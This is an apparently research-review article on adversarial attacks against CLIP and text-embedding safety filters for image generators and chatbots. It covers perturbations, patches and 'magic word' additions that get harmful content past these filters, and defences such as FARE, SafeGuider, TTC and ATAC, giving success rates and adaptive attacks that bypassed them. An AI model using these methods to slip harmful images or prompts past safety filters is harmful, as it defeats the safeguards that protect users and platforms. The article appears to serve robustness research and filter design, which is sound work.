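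They then submitted 100 altered pictures to each of several commercial services, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described only a hen in 52% of cases, GPT-4 in 34% and GPT-4o in 16%. Xu and colleagues report higher success rates of 80%, 64% and 54% because they also count answers that mention both the hen and the real subject. Much stronger models have since replaced all three, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. But they show that a perturbation made on a public encoder can mislead a service whose parameters the attacker has never seen.

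Perturbations transfer less well between encoders of different designs. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations made on ResNets, an older type of image network, worked poorly on vision transformers, the type used in most recent CLIP models. Perturbations made on vision transformers worked better on ResNets. In the ImageNet tests by Xu and colleagues, average success ranged from 85.1% on MobileNet classifiers to 40.8% on Swin, a transformer design. When they replaced CLIP with SigLIP as the source model, success on standard vision transformers fell from 63.4% to 14.7%.

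A developer can therefore gain some protection by choosing an unusual private encoder. But an attacker can prepare for an unknown encoder by using many public ones, and can improve an imperfect perturbation by querying the target. When Xu and colleagues used their ready-made perturbation as the starting point for an existing black-box attack on an ImageNet classifier, the average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350. A limit on submissions would have to be much stricter to stop the combined attack.

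### From wrong labels to harm filters

As with written words, a patch that causes many wrong labels does not necessarily make a filter miss many harmful images. The patch that reduced ViT-L/14's accuracy to 0.6% on ImageNet reduced it to 20.8% on CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, and Zheng and colleagues explain that an image is usually farther from the nearest class boundary when there are fewer classes. Whether a patch gets harmful images past a similarity filter depends on how far it lowers their scores, which neither retrieval nor classification accuracy measures.

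*Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that a single patch could get many different images past the Stable Diffusion checker.

A test by Huang and colleagues also gives some indirect evidence about false alarms. They made perturbations that raise any picture's similarity to a chosen phrase, for ten phrases. They applied one to a randomly chosen picture and ranked it among 3,900 pictures by similarity to the phrase. With 64 encoders available, the altered picture ranked about 168th on average, within the top 5%. Only one picture carried the perturbation, so this test is closer to a filter's task than the earlier searches, where every image carried the patch.

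If the phrase named a blocked concept, a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary pictures would also flag a picture in 168th place, but it would raise far too many false alarms to be useful. A threshold that flagged 1% would cut off at 39th place, so the same picture would pass. Individual ranks vary widely around the average, so some harmless pictures could still set off the stricter filter. Estimating their number would require the individual similarities.

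### Visibility and patch size

A square patch covering 3% of a picture is easy to see, so a person who checks the image is likely to notice it. Visibility matters less when software makes the decision alone. Brown and colleagues say that people who notice a patch may not understand its purpose and may take it for art. They also made patches that look like tie-dye patterns, and these patches kept much of their effect.

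Whole-image perturbations are harder to see, but making them less visible lowers the attack's success rate. Xu and colleagues asked ten volunteers experienced in adversarial robustness to judge altered pictures. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the volunteers saw no perturbation in 64.5% of the pictures. At 32/255 they usually noticed it, although they called only 32.7% of the pictures abnormal. On CIFAR-10, reducing the budget from 32/255 to 16/255 lowered the attack's success rate from 96.3% to 71.1%.

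Reusing a pattern also helps the defender. If thousands of uploads carry the same pattern, a platform that obtains one copy can search for the others, much as fingerprint matching finds known pictures. This doesn't work when the attacker calculates a separate change for each image, because the uploads then have no pattern in common. The advantage may not last long, though, since an attacker can make a new patch in less than a day.

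Huang and colleagues tested two CLIP encoders trained to resist pixel changes of up to 2/255. With the whole-image perturbation, the encoders lost only 13.4% and 6.6% of their accuracy on average, but with an adversarial patch they lost about 96%. Training against small changes across the whole image evidently gave no protection against large changes in one place.

However, Huang and colleagues penalised larger patches rather than fixing the patch's area, and the penalty was three times weaker with 64 source encoders than with 16. On the nine ordinary encoders, the average loss from a patch rose from 49.9% with 16 source encoders to 96.0% with 64. Larger patches may explain some of that increase, and a patch that covers much of a picture would be little use to someone who wants viewers to see the picture.

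### Resizing, compression and cameras

Platforms usually resize and compress uploads before filtering them. Zheng and colleagues always put their patch in the same corner, at the same size, on images already scaled for the encoder, so their results don't show what happens when a platform crops out part of the patch.

Xu and colleagues prepared for such changes by randomly rotating, shifting, rescaling and partly covering the pictures while making the perturbation. This step was also essential for transfer. Without it, the success rate on four types of ImageNet classifier fell to between 0.4% and 11.5%.

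They also tested whether compressing or blurring pictures could reveal which ones had been altered. If the perturbation were fragile, this processing should move an altered picture's embedding more than an ordinary picture's. The two groups overlapped so much that the test could barely separate them. This suggests that the perturbation survives ordinary processing, but it doesn't measure how often the attack succeeds afterwards. For AdvCLIP, Zhou and colleagues found that adding random noise to images weakened the patch only slightly while making the model noticeably less accurate.

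Photographing a patch introduces further problems, such as lighting, distance and angle. Brown and colleagues recommend keeping their printed patch within 20 degrees of upright. On a phone app they had not designed it for, the patch worked only when it filled a large part of the picture. These limits matter for live video, but someone who uploads a file can avoid them by inserting the patch digitally.

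Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, designed a wearable patch for infrared cameras, which record heat. They restricted it to a simple pattern of curved lines because infrared images show little fine detail. They searched for the pattern using the encoder's embeddings but not its parameters or gradients. Attackers might therefore be able to target a company that keeps its encoder private but gives customers the embeddings, for example to power a search tool.

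Hu and colleagues added the patch digitally to 300 infrared images of people and tested four CLIP encoders adapted to such images. An attack succeeded if the encoder chose any of 79 other labels over "person". The success rate was 94.3% on OpenAI's ViT-L/14, 61.7% on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, 48.0% on EVA-CLIP's ViT-G/14 and 34.3% on Meta-CLIP's ViT-L/14. The highest and lowest rates come from encoders with the same ViT-L/14 architecture, so the difference probably comes from how they were trained. Hu and colleagues also filmed a person wearing the patch at distances of about 6 to 13 metres, and report that it still had an effect.

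## Experiments on filters that compare text

People who use a hosted image generator or chatbot usually control only the words they type, so many services check text as well as pictures. A prompt filter applies the similarity rule to the user's request before the model runs, and an output filter applies it to a chatbot's answer before the user sees it. Both compare text with text, so the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings does not affect them. But text embeddings are also unevenly spread, and changing words poses a different problem for an attacker than changing pixels.

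### Latent Guard, an early prompt filter

In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) built a prompt filter for image generators that use CLIP's text encoder. They started from a weakness of plain similarity, which is that the embedding summarises the whole prompt, so unrelated words dilute the match with a harmful concept. In "a man gets murdered", for example, only the last word relates to the concept "murder".

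Latent Guard adds a small trained layer on top of the text encoder. For each concept on a list, the layer gives more weight to the words in the prompt that relate to that concept and produces a new embedding of the prompt. The filter blocks the prompt if this embedding's cosine similarity to the concept's embedding is above a fixed threshold. A developer can add concepts to the list without retraining.

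The layer's training data came from a language model, which wrote harmful prompts around 578 concepts. The model then rewrote each prompt without the harmful part, producing harmless versions such as "a man gets kissed". Training moves the harmful prompt's embedding towards its concept and the harmless version's embedding away from it.

The table gives results for harmful prompts that name the concept, use a synonym for it, or replace it with text from an automated attack. Each figure is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

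| Method | Concept named | Synonym | Attack text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP similarity | 0.697 | 0.587 | 0.504 |
| BERTScore, another similarity measure | 0.783 | 0.591 | 0.481 |
| Latent Guard | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 |

Plain CLIP similarity is a poor prompt filter even without an attacker. Latent Guard does far better, still scoring between 0.913 and 0.944 on 145 concepts it had not seen in training. Much of the gain comes from training on harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts. When Liu and colleagues trained without them, the score on attack text fell from 0.908 to 0.587.

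The attack in this test tried to give each altered prompt the same CLIP embedding as the original harmful prompt. Latent Guard uses the same encoder, so a perfect attack would give it exactly the embedding it had learned to detect. The match was evidently only rough, since otherwise plain CLIP similarity would have scored 0.697 on the attack text too. Latent Guard performed well on these rough matches, but the attack did not try to evade it, so the 0.908 score applies to an attacker who is unaware of the filter.

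A language model with 7 billion parameters, told to classify each prompt, was more accurate than Latent Guard on the attack text (86.7% against 82.9%) but less accurate when the prompt named the concept (74.7% against 86.8%). It took 0.383 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard's extra layer took about a thousandth of a second.

Latent Guard also depends on its list of concepts. When the researchers removed half of them, its accuracy on a separate collection of prompts fell from 79.4% to 60.0%.

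### Why words are harder to adjust than pixels

Text changes in whole letters or words, so an attacker cannot build up tiny changes as in an image attack. Stable Diffusion's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), which gives the attacker a few dozen large, separate choices, compared with the image attacker's 150,528 small ones. The gradient can still give a direction in which to move a token's internal vector, but there is usually no real token at the resulting point, so the attacker has to try a nearby one. This makes automated searches on text clumsy, so a failed search is weaker evidence for a defence than a failed pixel attack would be.

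A small change is also hard to define. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, measure a change by the number of characters an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. They avoid attacks that swap whole words because these often alter the meaning, and cite an earlier study in which 56.5% of such attacks did. Changing even one letter can produce a different word, which makes an image generator draw a different object, so in their tests with image generators they rule out changes that create another English word.

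A tester can try every single-character change to a prompt and know for certain whether any of them works, which isn't possible with changes to pixels. A 60-character sentence has 121 places for a change (the characters themselves and the 61 gaps around them), so an alphabet of 100 characters gives about 12,100 possible single changes. Two changes already give about 73 million combinations. A real attacker can go further and rewrite the whole prompt, provided the generator still produces the intended picture.

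Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained CLIP text encoders to resist character changes, extending a method that Schlarmann and other researchers had introduced for image encoders in 2024. Write f for the original encoder, g for the new one, S for a sentence and S′ for an altered version of it. For each sentence, the method searches for the S′ that makes

‖f(S) − g(S′)‖²

as large as possible, and then adjusts g to make it smaller. The new encoder thus learns to give a misspelled sentence nearly the same embedding that the original encoder gave the correct one. This objective suits a similarity filter well. If embeddings and concept vectors all have length 1, moving an embedding by a distance d can't change its similarity to any concept vector by more than d.

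The researchers tested the encoders by having them sort news items by topic while an attacker changed one character in each item. Training against such changes raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.3%, which still left more than a third of the items in the wrong category. Training on random character changes, without searching for the worst one, gave roughly half of the improvement. The trained encoder also remained more accurate than the original when the attacker could change up to five characters. The main experiments cover classification, search and image generation but do not test a harm filter, and training against misspellings does not prepare an encoder for synonyms or paraphrases.

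### The uneven spread of text embeddings

In many text encoders, all the embeddings lean towards one shared direction, an uneven spread that researchers call anisotropy. If embeddings spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have a cosine similarity of about 0. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, cite earlier work on anisotropy, including a 2019 paper by Ethayarajh on BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. In 2018, Mu and Viswanath proposed a correction that subtracts the average embedding and then removes the strongest remaining directions of variation.

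Liang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking LLMs' Safeguard with Universal Magic Words for Text Embedding Models*, measured average similarities between Wikipedia entries. The last column compares each entry with a version of it in simpler English.

| Encoder | Two different entries | Entry and simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| sentence-t5-base | 0.71 | 0.96 |
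| e5-base-v2 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| jina-embeddings-v2-base-en | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1 | 0.36 | 0.90 |

The meaning of a 0.75 similarity therefore depends on the encoder that produced it. A threshold of 0.75 would flag most pairs of unrelated texts with Qwen2.5-0.5B but almost none with nomic-embed-text-v1.

The averages also give the strength of the shared direction. The average similarity of two independently chosen texts equals the squared length of the mean embedding, so for sentence-t5-base the mean has a length of √0.71, or 0.84. Ren and colleagues measured these lengths directly for five encoders and found values from 0.19 to 0.85. For nomic-embed-text-v1, the one encoder in both studies, they found a length of 0.59, which gives an average similarity of 0.35, close to the 0.36 in the table.

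Re-centring removes the shared part by subtracting μ from every embedding and scaling the result back to length 1. Take two texts whose similarity in sentence-t5-base is 0.80, and assume that what remains of each embedding after the subtraction is at a right angle to μ. The shared part contributes 0.71 to the similarity, which leaves 0.09. Each remainder has a squared length of 1 − 0.71, or 0.29, so the new similarity is

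(0.80 − 0.71) / 0.29 ≈ 0.31

After re-centring, a pair with the average similarity of 0.71 scores 0, and a pair at 0.96 scores 0.86. The scores become easier to interpret, but their order stays the same. For texts that fit the assumption, a filter with a threshold of 0.80 before re-centring gives the same verdicts as one with a threshold of 0.31 afterwards.

Re-centring helps with texts that have an unusually large component along the shared direction. If an altered text has a component of 0.95 instead of the usual 0.84, its similarity to a matching concept rises from 0.80 to 0.85, and its similarity to an unrelated concept rises from 0.71 to 0.80. A filter with a threshold of 0.78 would then flag the text for unrelated concepts. The gap between a match and a non-match also shrinks from 0.09 to 0.05, which makes them harder to distinguish. Re-centring returns the two similarities to about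 0.3 and 0.

Liang and colleagues found that fixed additions exploiting this shared direction could bring several kinds of classifier trained on text embeddings close to chance.

### Testing the repair

Liang and colleagues proposed re-centring as a fix and tested it on sentence-t5-base. It restored most or all of the classifiers' performance and improved their results on unaltered text. A related correction, which rescales every number in the embedding to the same spread, gave little protection and sometimes made things worse.

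However, they found the additions before they applied re-centring. An attacker who knew about re-centring would search again with it in place, looking for text that moves the re-centred embedding. The experiment therefore shows that re-centring cancels one known set of additions, but not how well it withstands an informed attacker. It would probably work less well against one, because it removes only one of several hundred directions and leaves the encoder's behaviour in the others unchanged.

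Evening out every direction lowered accuracy when Ren and colleagues tested it on ordinary language tasks. Whitening, which gives every direction the same spread, reduced the average scores of all five encoders by 0.64 to 5.18 percentage points, whereas removing only the shared direction changed them by between −0.05 and +0.69 points. Some of the unevenness evidently carries meaning. In a larger comparison, removing the shared direction clearly improved classification for 29 of 38 encoders and clearly harmed none, although the researchers had favoured encoders with a strong shared direction when choosing the 38. These tests measured accuracy and involved no attacker, so they support removing the shared direction as an improvement to a filter that takes little computation, but they are not evidence of security.

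A filter can compare each prompt with harmless examples as well as harmful ones. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a filter with a fixed threshold per concept is fragile because an attacker only has to push one score slightly below the threshold. Its system retrieves the stored harmful and harmless prompts closest to the new one, and a small classifier weighs the two distances. The system then blurs the harmful parts of the image instead of refusing the request, so that an attacker gets no plain yes or no to learn from. It removed 96.7% to 99.7% of the nudity that unprotected Stable Diffusion produced from four collections of prompts, compared with 71.2% to 74.7% for the Stable Diffusion safety checker.

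Zhang and colleagues reason that an attacker cannot easily imitate the whole range of harmless prompts. But the system compares a prompt only with the nearest stored examples, so an attacker's prompt would need to resemble only a few harmless ones. The results on the four collections do not test this, because the collections existed before the system did.

### SafeGuider's low success rate under attack

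The best evidence for embedding-based filters comes from *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025). Its detector is closely related to a similarity filter, but it learns a boundary from examples and uses no concept vectors or hand-set similarity thresholds. It passes the embedding that Stable Diffusion's own text encoder produces at the end-of-prompt marker, a vector of 768 numbers, to a small three-layer network. The network returns a safety score between 0 and 1, and the system treats any prompt that scores 0.5 or lower as unsafe. The researchers built the detector from 19,860 prompts, a little under half of them harmless, and held back about a fifth for testing.

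SafeGuider removes words from an unsafe prompt until the network rates the rest as safe, while keeping the embedding reasonably similar to the original. It then generates a picture from the remaining words instead of refusing the prompt.

On six existing sets of prompts for sexual images, the detector missed between 0.01% and 5.48% of them. Its miss rate was highest on the I2P set, where the Stable Diffusion safety checker missed 40.28%. The detector wrongly flagged only 0.70% and 0.15% of the captions in two harmless collections, while GuardT2I, a competing filter, rejected 73% and 48%.

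Qi and colleagues then tested SafeGuider against an attacker who knows both the generator and the detector. They adapted an existing gradient-based attack to pursue two goals together, a harmful image and a safe verdict, and varied the weight on each. They measured success as

share of prompts that get past the detector × share of those that produce a harmful image

This measure makes sense because a prompt that evades the detector but produces a harmless image doesn't help the attacker. With all the weight on harm, 0.46% of the prompts got past the detector and all of those produced harmful images, for a success rate of 0.46%. With all the weight on evasion, 7.34% got past but only 13.33% of those produced harmful images, for a success rate of 0.98%. Equal weights gave the highest success rate, 1.84%. Without SafeGuider, the original prompts succeeded 87.22% of the time.

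The researchers attribute the low rate to a conflict between the two goals. The detector and the generator use the same encoding of the prompt, so changing the prompt until the detector classifies its embedding as harmless also gives the generator a less harmful description, which leads to a less harmful image. In their examples, the prompts that evaded the detector did produce much milder images.

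### When evasion costs the attacker the picture

This argument is persuasive where it applies, and the advantage is real. The image filters in earlier sections lack it because pictures are meant for people, who are unaffected by pixel changes that move a CLIP embedding a long way, so an attacker can fool the filter and lose nothing. The same is true of a chatbot's output filter, since a person can ignore a few odd words that alter the embedding. SafeGuider's good result is therefore compatible with the vulnerability of the text classifiers.

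The conflict depends first on the filter and the generator sharing a text encoder. SafeGuider shares one with Stable Diffusion 1.4, the only generator in the adaptive test. But Qi and colleagues also suggest running the detector with a separate CLIP encoder in front of other generators, and an attacker could then look for prompts that the two encoders represent differently. *Mind the Gap*, a 2026 attack paper that shares its title with the study of CLIP's modality gap, found that such differences between filters and generators let harmful prompts through on several systems. Giving the filter a more robust text encoder while the generator keeps the old one would create the same kind of difference. Some newer designs use the same encoder for both. For example, *InGuard* (2026) describes a prompt classifier that works on the generator's own text embeddings, for recent models such as FLUX.2 and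 Qwen-Image.

Even when they share an encoder, the detector receives less information than the generator. Stable Diffusion uses all 77 vectors that the encoder produces, or 59,136 numbers, while SafeGuider's detector uses only the 768 numbers in the vector at the end marker. Qi and colleagues show that this vector gathers information from the whole prompt, but it can still omit some of it. When they replaced the vector with one from a harmless prompt, the prompt got past the detector, but they argue that no prompt a user could type would produce such a combination. Their argument rules out an exact replacement but doesn't establish how close a real prompt could come.

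The other condition is that the attack searched well, and there are signs that it didn't. When evasion was the only goal, the attack could in principle have turned every prompt into an innocent caption, and the detector passes more than 99% of those. A competent search without limits should have succeeded almost every time, but this one succeeded for 7.34% of prompts. Either it could change only part of each prompt or it got stuck. This is the same kind of check as the plain grey square for image attacks, and it suggests that a stronger attacker could achieve well above 1.84%.

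The choice of prompts matters too, because an informed attacker would start with the kind that works best. The adaptive test used the P4D set, on which only 0.46% of the unmodified prompts got past the detector. On I2P, 5.48% got past with no adaptation. If half of those produced harmful images, the success rate would be about 2.7%, which is higher than the best result of the adaptive attack.

The rates of 0.46%, 1.84% and 7.34% are also based on small counts. They correspond to 1, 4 and 16 prompts out of 218, which appears to be the size of the set. Four successes in 218 are compatible with a true rate of about 0.5% to 4.6% for this one attack on similar prompts. The 1.84% rate is for the best single setting, but a real attacker could try every setting on each prompt and keep whatever worked.

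*AEGIS* (2026) gives the conflicting-goals argument some further support. It adjusts the generator's internal workings instead of filtering prompts. Its developers tested it with a white-box attack designed to avoid triggering the defence while keeping the prompt's embedding close to the original, and they report that the attack did not lead to unsafe images. But the attack could alter only a few tokens at the end of each prompt, so this test has much the same limitation as SafeGuider's.

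No independent group appears to have re-tested SafeGuider. There is more reason to expect it to hold up than there was for most of the language-model defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed, at least when the generator shares its encoder. A tester would need to start with prompts that already get through, apply several gradient-free search methods, and count a prompt as a failure of the defence if any method produces a harmful image.

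## Trials of defences

A filter that screens uploaded pictures lacks SafeGuider's advantage, because an attacker can fool it without spoiling the picture. Its developer has to make the embedding harder to move, correct it after an attack, or prove that it cannot move far enough to change the filter's decision. Researchers have tried all three on CLIP. The value of their results depends on what each defence assumes about the attacker, how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and who tried to break it.

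### Training the encoder on attacked images

The two defences whose claims held up in the 2018 re-test both used adversarial training. Training CLIP this way from the start would take a lot of computation, so researchers fine-tune only the image encoder of a trained model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (Naghavian and Tavassolipour, 2025) describes the procedure as two loops. The inner loop runs PGD against the current encoder to find the change δ, within the perturbation budget, that maximises the encoder's error on an image. The outer loop adjusts the encoder's parameters to reduce that error. The adjusted encoder has different weak points, so the inner loop then searches for new changes.

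The methods differ mainly in how they define the error. TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses labelled images. Write φ(x) for the embedding of image x, tₖ for the text embedding of class k, and y for the correct class. TeCoA reduces

max over δ of −log [ exp(cos(φ(x + δ), t_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(x + δ), tₖ)) ]

so that an attacked picture of a dog stays closer to the words for a dog than to the names of the other classes. FARE, the 2024 method by Christian Schlarmann and colleagues that Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted to text, needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy φ₀ of the original encoder and reduces

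max over δ of ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²

so that an attacked picture gets nearly the embedding that the unaltered picture had before fine-tuning.

FARE suits a similarity filter better than TeCoA. FARE is designed to keep each embedding close to where it was, so the old concept vectors and thresholds should still roughly fit. TeCoA's training loss, like CLIP's own, depends only on how the correct label's similarity compares with the other labels'. The scores themselves can therefore shift, and a developer would have to reset every threshold. TeCoA also trains the encoder on a fixed list of classes, which may have nothing to do with the harm the filter is meant to detect.

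In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several CLIP models on ImageNet with both methods and a budget of 4/255. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for one of them, ConvNeXt-B. The attacks used the same budget.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked | 13 other collections, unaltered | 13 other collections, attacked |
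|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 0.0% | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 62.6% | 23.4% | 60.2% | 28.4% |
| TeCoA | 67.1% | 35.3% | 56.2% | 31.8% |

TeCoA and FARE both make the encoder more resistant to attack, but it still misclassifies most attacked images. Both also reduce its accuracy on unattacked images. TeCoA, which uses ImageNet's labels in training, loses less accuracy than FARE on ImageNet but more on the other datasets.

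The choice of training images probably matters too. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on the much smaller TinyImageNet collection, also with a budget of 4/255. Averaged over 16 test collections, robust accuracy was only 3.67% with FARE and 10.03% with TeCoA. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 61.51% to 46.17% with FARE and 35.57% with TeCoA. The models and test collections differed from those in the table, so the comparison is loose.

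In a later method, Naghavian and Tavassolipour multiply part of each image's error by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the encoder gives the correct label under attack, so training concentrates on the images where attacks fool the encoder most easily. They report higher robust accuracy than two earlier methods against AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255. Their method also keeps the new encoder's embedding of an attacked image close to the original encoder's embedding of the same image. For a filter, this looks riskier than using the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered image as the target, as FARE does, because a change that fools the new encoder may well fool the original too, and training would then pull the new encoder towards a wrong embedding.

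### A filter for pictures of guns

Classification accuracy only indirectly shows how well a harm filter works, as the experiments with patches showed. Croce and colleagues also used their encoders in a small filter that had to separate three gun classes in ImageNet (assault rifles, rifles and revolvers) from ten harmless ones, such as koalas, fire engines and desktop computers. The filter stored the embeddings of 500 photographs of guns and 500 of animals and everyday objects, all from Flickr. It used no text or threshold, and gave each new image the label of the stored image with the highest cosine similarity.

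The attacker tried to hide 1,000 gun images by moving their embeddings towards those of harmless images, using up to 500 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice that used in fine-tuning. The attacker had access to the encoder but not the stored images. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on DreamSim, which joins the embeddings of three encoders, and on LipSim, a network designed so that small changes to an image provably cannot change its output much.

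| Encoder | Harmless images passed | Gun images caught | Gun images caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 83.6% | 99.1% | 9.9% |
| CLIP with FARE | 85.8% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 83.2% | 97.6% | 87.4% |
| DreamSim, three encoders | 79.4% | 98.2% | 19.5% |
| LipSim, more robust version | 74.5% | 70.4% | 44.2% |

Under attack, ordinary CLIP went from catching nearly every gun to missing nine in ten, while the FARE encoder missed only about one in thirteen. On unaltered images, FARE's gun detection rate was one percentage point lower than ordinary CLIP's, and it passed slightly more of the harmless images. An embedding filter can therefore be far more robust than the Stable Diffusion checker, which PGD defeated on every image with about a third of this attack budget.

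The filter may do worse in practice, however. The test images came from ImageNet's training set, and the researchers had fine-tuned the encoders on ImageNet, so the encoders had probably been trained on attacked versions of the same pictures. Guns are also easy to tell from koalas, yet the filter still flagged 14.2% of the harmless images. A real filter would have to deal with toy guns, power drills and film posters. Because the filter compares two groups of stored images, the result also does not show whether similarities to a phrase would stay above a fixed threshold.

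### The same encoders on explicit images

A second test by Croce and colleagues used explicit pictures from a separate collection. The filter stored 500 explicit images, 500 neutral ones and 500 suggestive ones, using the suggestive group for an "uncertain" verdict. Without an attack, it caught 92.2% of explicit images with the FARE encoder and 91.6% with ordinary CLIP. Under attack with a budget of 8/255, the rates fell to 75.0% with FARE and 4.2% with CLIP. FARE's drop of 17 points, compared with fewer than six on guns, would be consistent with familiar images having helped in the gun test, although explicit pictures may simply be harder.

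In this test, TeCoA on a ViT-B/16 encoder caught only 32.2% of explicit images before any attack, compared with 94.8% for FARE. TeCoA depends on a class list, and ImageNet's has no class for explicit images, so fine-tuning evidently damaged the encoder's ability to recognise them.

The filter was much easier to trick into false alarms. With the FARE encoder, it passed 88.6% of neutral images, but only 50.6% when an attacker tried to make them look explicit. It labelled about two-thirds of the rest explicit and one-third uncertain.

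The researchers checked their attack properly on another task, judging which of two pictures looks more like a third. Accuracy fell to zero when the budget was large enough, 1,000 steps did no more damage than 50 under the pixel budget, and an attack without gradients found nothing new. But they did not use knowledge of the stored images to attack either of the fine-tuned filters, and such knowledge can matter a great deal. LAION's NSFW detector still caught 28.2% of explicit images when they attacked it through its CLIP encoder alone, but caught none when the attack also used the small network on top of the encoder. The 92.4% and 75.0% therefore come from tests against a partly informed attacker, and a fully informed one could do better.

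The training also covers only small changes spread over the whole image, and similar training gave no protection against Huang and colleagues' adversarial patches.

### Defences that act when an image arrives

Test-time defences try to correct each image as it comes in, with little or no training. Xing and colleagues proposed the first one for CLIP, called test-time counterattacks (TTC). They had noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of an ordinary one, as if the attack had trapped it. TTC adds noise n and measures

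‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

If the result is at least 0.2, the defence changes nothing in the image beyond the noise. Otherwise it alters the pixels over several steps to move the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, in the hope that the new embedding will match the image better.

Against an attack budget of 1/255, TTC raised average robust accuracy across 16 datasets from 2.70% to 39.17% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by less than two points. Against a budget of 4/255, average robust accuracy with TTC was 20.63%. Defending against the larger budget required a stronger setting, which lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 59.69% to 34.00%. The defender cannot know which budget an attacker will choose.

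In all these results, the attacker has the encoder but does not know about TTC. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks have got past earlier test-time defences, and they outline one against their own defence but give no results for it. Su and Balogh ran that attack in *ATAC* (2025) and report that TTC's robust accuracy over six collections fell from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Their own defence, also called ATAC, flips the image and rotates it by 15 and 30 degrees each way, which gives five altered views. For each view xᵢ it calculates how far the embedding moves,

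dᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f(x)

and checks whether the five movements point in nearly the same direction. For ordinary images they scatter. For attacked images they tend to agree, because each rotation undoes part of the attack, and ATAC then moves the embedding a long way in their average direction. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, which would push the embedding the wrong way and looks like a misprint.)

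Against ordinary PGD with a budget of 4/255, ATAC classified 80.9% of attacked images correctly, compared with 60.2% of unaltered ones. A defence should not do better on attacked images than on unaltered ones. Su and Balogh investigated and concluded that ATAC could recover the correct label because PGD pushes the embedding directly away from it, and reversing the push undoes the attack. When they used an attack that aimed at a chosen wrong label instead, ATAC's average accuracy across six collections fell from 81.4% to 35.4%.

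They also ran PGD with a budget of 127.5/255 (0.5) to see whether a stronger attack would make the correct answer even easier to recover. ATAC's accuracy rose to 88.7%. This result shows, by the grey-square check at the same budget, that ordinary PGD was the wrong attack for testing ATAC.

To their credit, Su and Balogh then attacked their own defence with full knowledge of how it works. One attack tried to avoid triggering the correction and left 24.3% of images correctly classified. The other let the correction happen and searched for changes that would still fool the model afterwards, which left 7.2%. They call this "nontrivial" robustness and point out that attacking ATAC takes longer than attacking TTC, but it still takes only about two-thirds of a second per image.

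A method from September 2026 changes the encoder slightly. In *Backdoor as Probe* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues borrow an idea from backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden response to a secret trigger. Here the defender plants the response, and the trigger is the shift that attacks cause inside the encoder. The researchers averaged this shift over 1,000 attacked ImageNet pictures and kept the part that ordinary images hardly ever produce, which gives a direction t. They then edited the weights W of one layer to

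W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

For an internal vector h, the edited layer adds y × (t · h) / ‖t‖² to its usual output. The addition is near zero for most ordinary images and large for most attacked ones, so the defender can detect an attack by measuring the output along y. Images flagged as attacked go through three correction steps. All others take 3.75 milliseconds each instead of 3.37.

Average robust accuracy over 16 collections rose from 1.0% to 52.3% with an attack budget of 1/255, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.5 points. Wang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that penalises changes that set off the detector. With the most effective of three penalty weights, it lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 39.6% to 27.2%.

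| Defence | Budget ε | Test images | Attack unaware of the defence | Best adaptive attack | Who ran the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 4/255 | Six collections | 16.5% | 1.3% | Su and Balogh |
| ATAC | 4/255 | Six collections | 76.7% | 7.2% | Su and Balogh, its developers |
| Backdoor as Probe | 1/255 | ImageNet | 39.6% | 27.2% | Wang and colleagues, its developers |

The last row looks best partly because its test was the easiest. The budget was a quarter of that in the other tests, and the attack took only ten steps. It was designed to avoid the detector but did not account for the correction that follows. Against ATAC, accounting for the correction did far more damage than avoiding the detector. The attack was also weaker at the highest penalty than at the middle one, so an attacker who tried all three penalties on each image and kept whatever worked would probably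 push the result below 27.2%.

These methods already do poorly against stronger standard attacks. Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255 on four groups of image collections, without adapting it to any defence. TTC scored between 0.0% and 0.6%, and their own method scored between 8.2% and 35.3%.

All three papers measure classification, where the correct label only has to score higher than the others. A correction has to do more for a similarity filter, because it must raise a disguised image's similarity back above a fixed threshold.

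### Using CLIP to detect the attack

A platform might instead look for signs of tampering and reject any image that shows them. Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) present such a detector in *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*. It uses CLIP to measure the cosine similarity between an image and each of ten phrases that describe noise, odd textures or tampering. The researchers found the direction in which these ten numbers vary most across 200 clean images, and an image's score is its position along that direction.

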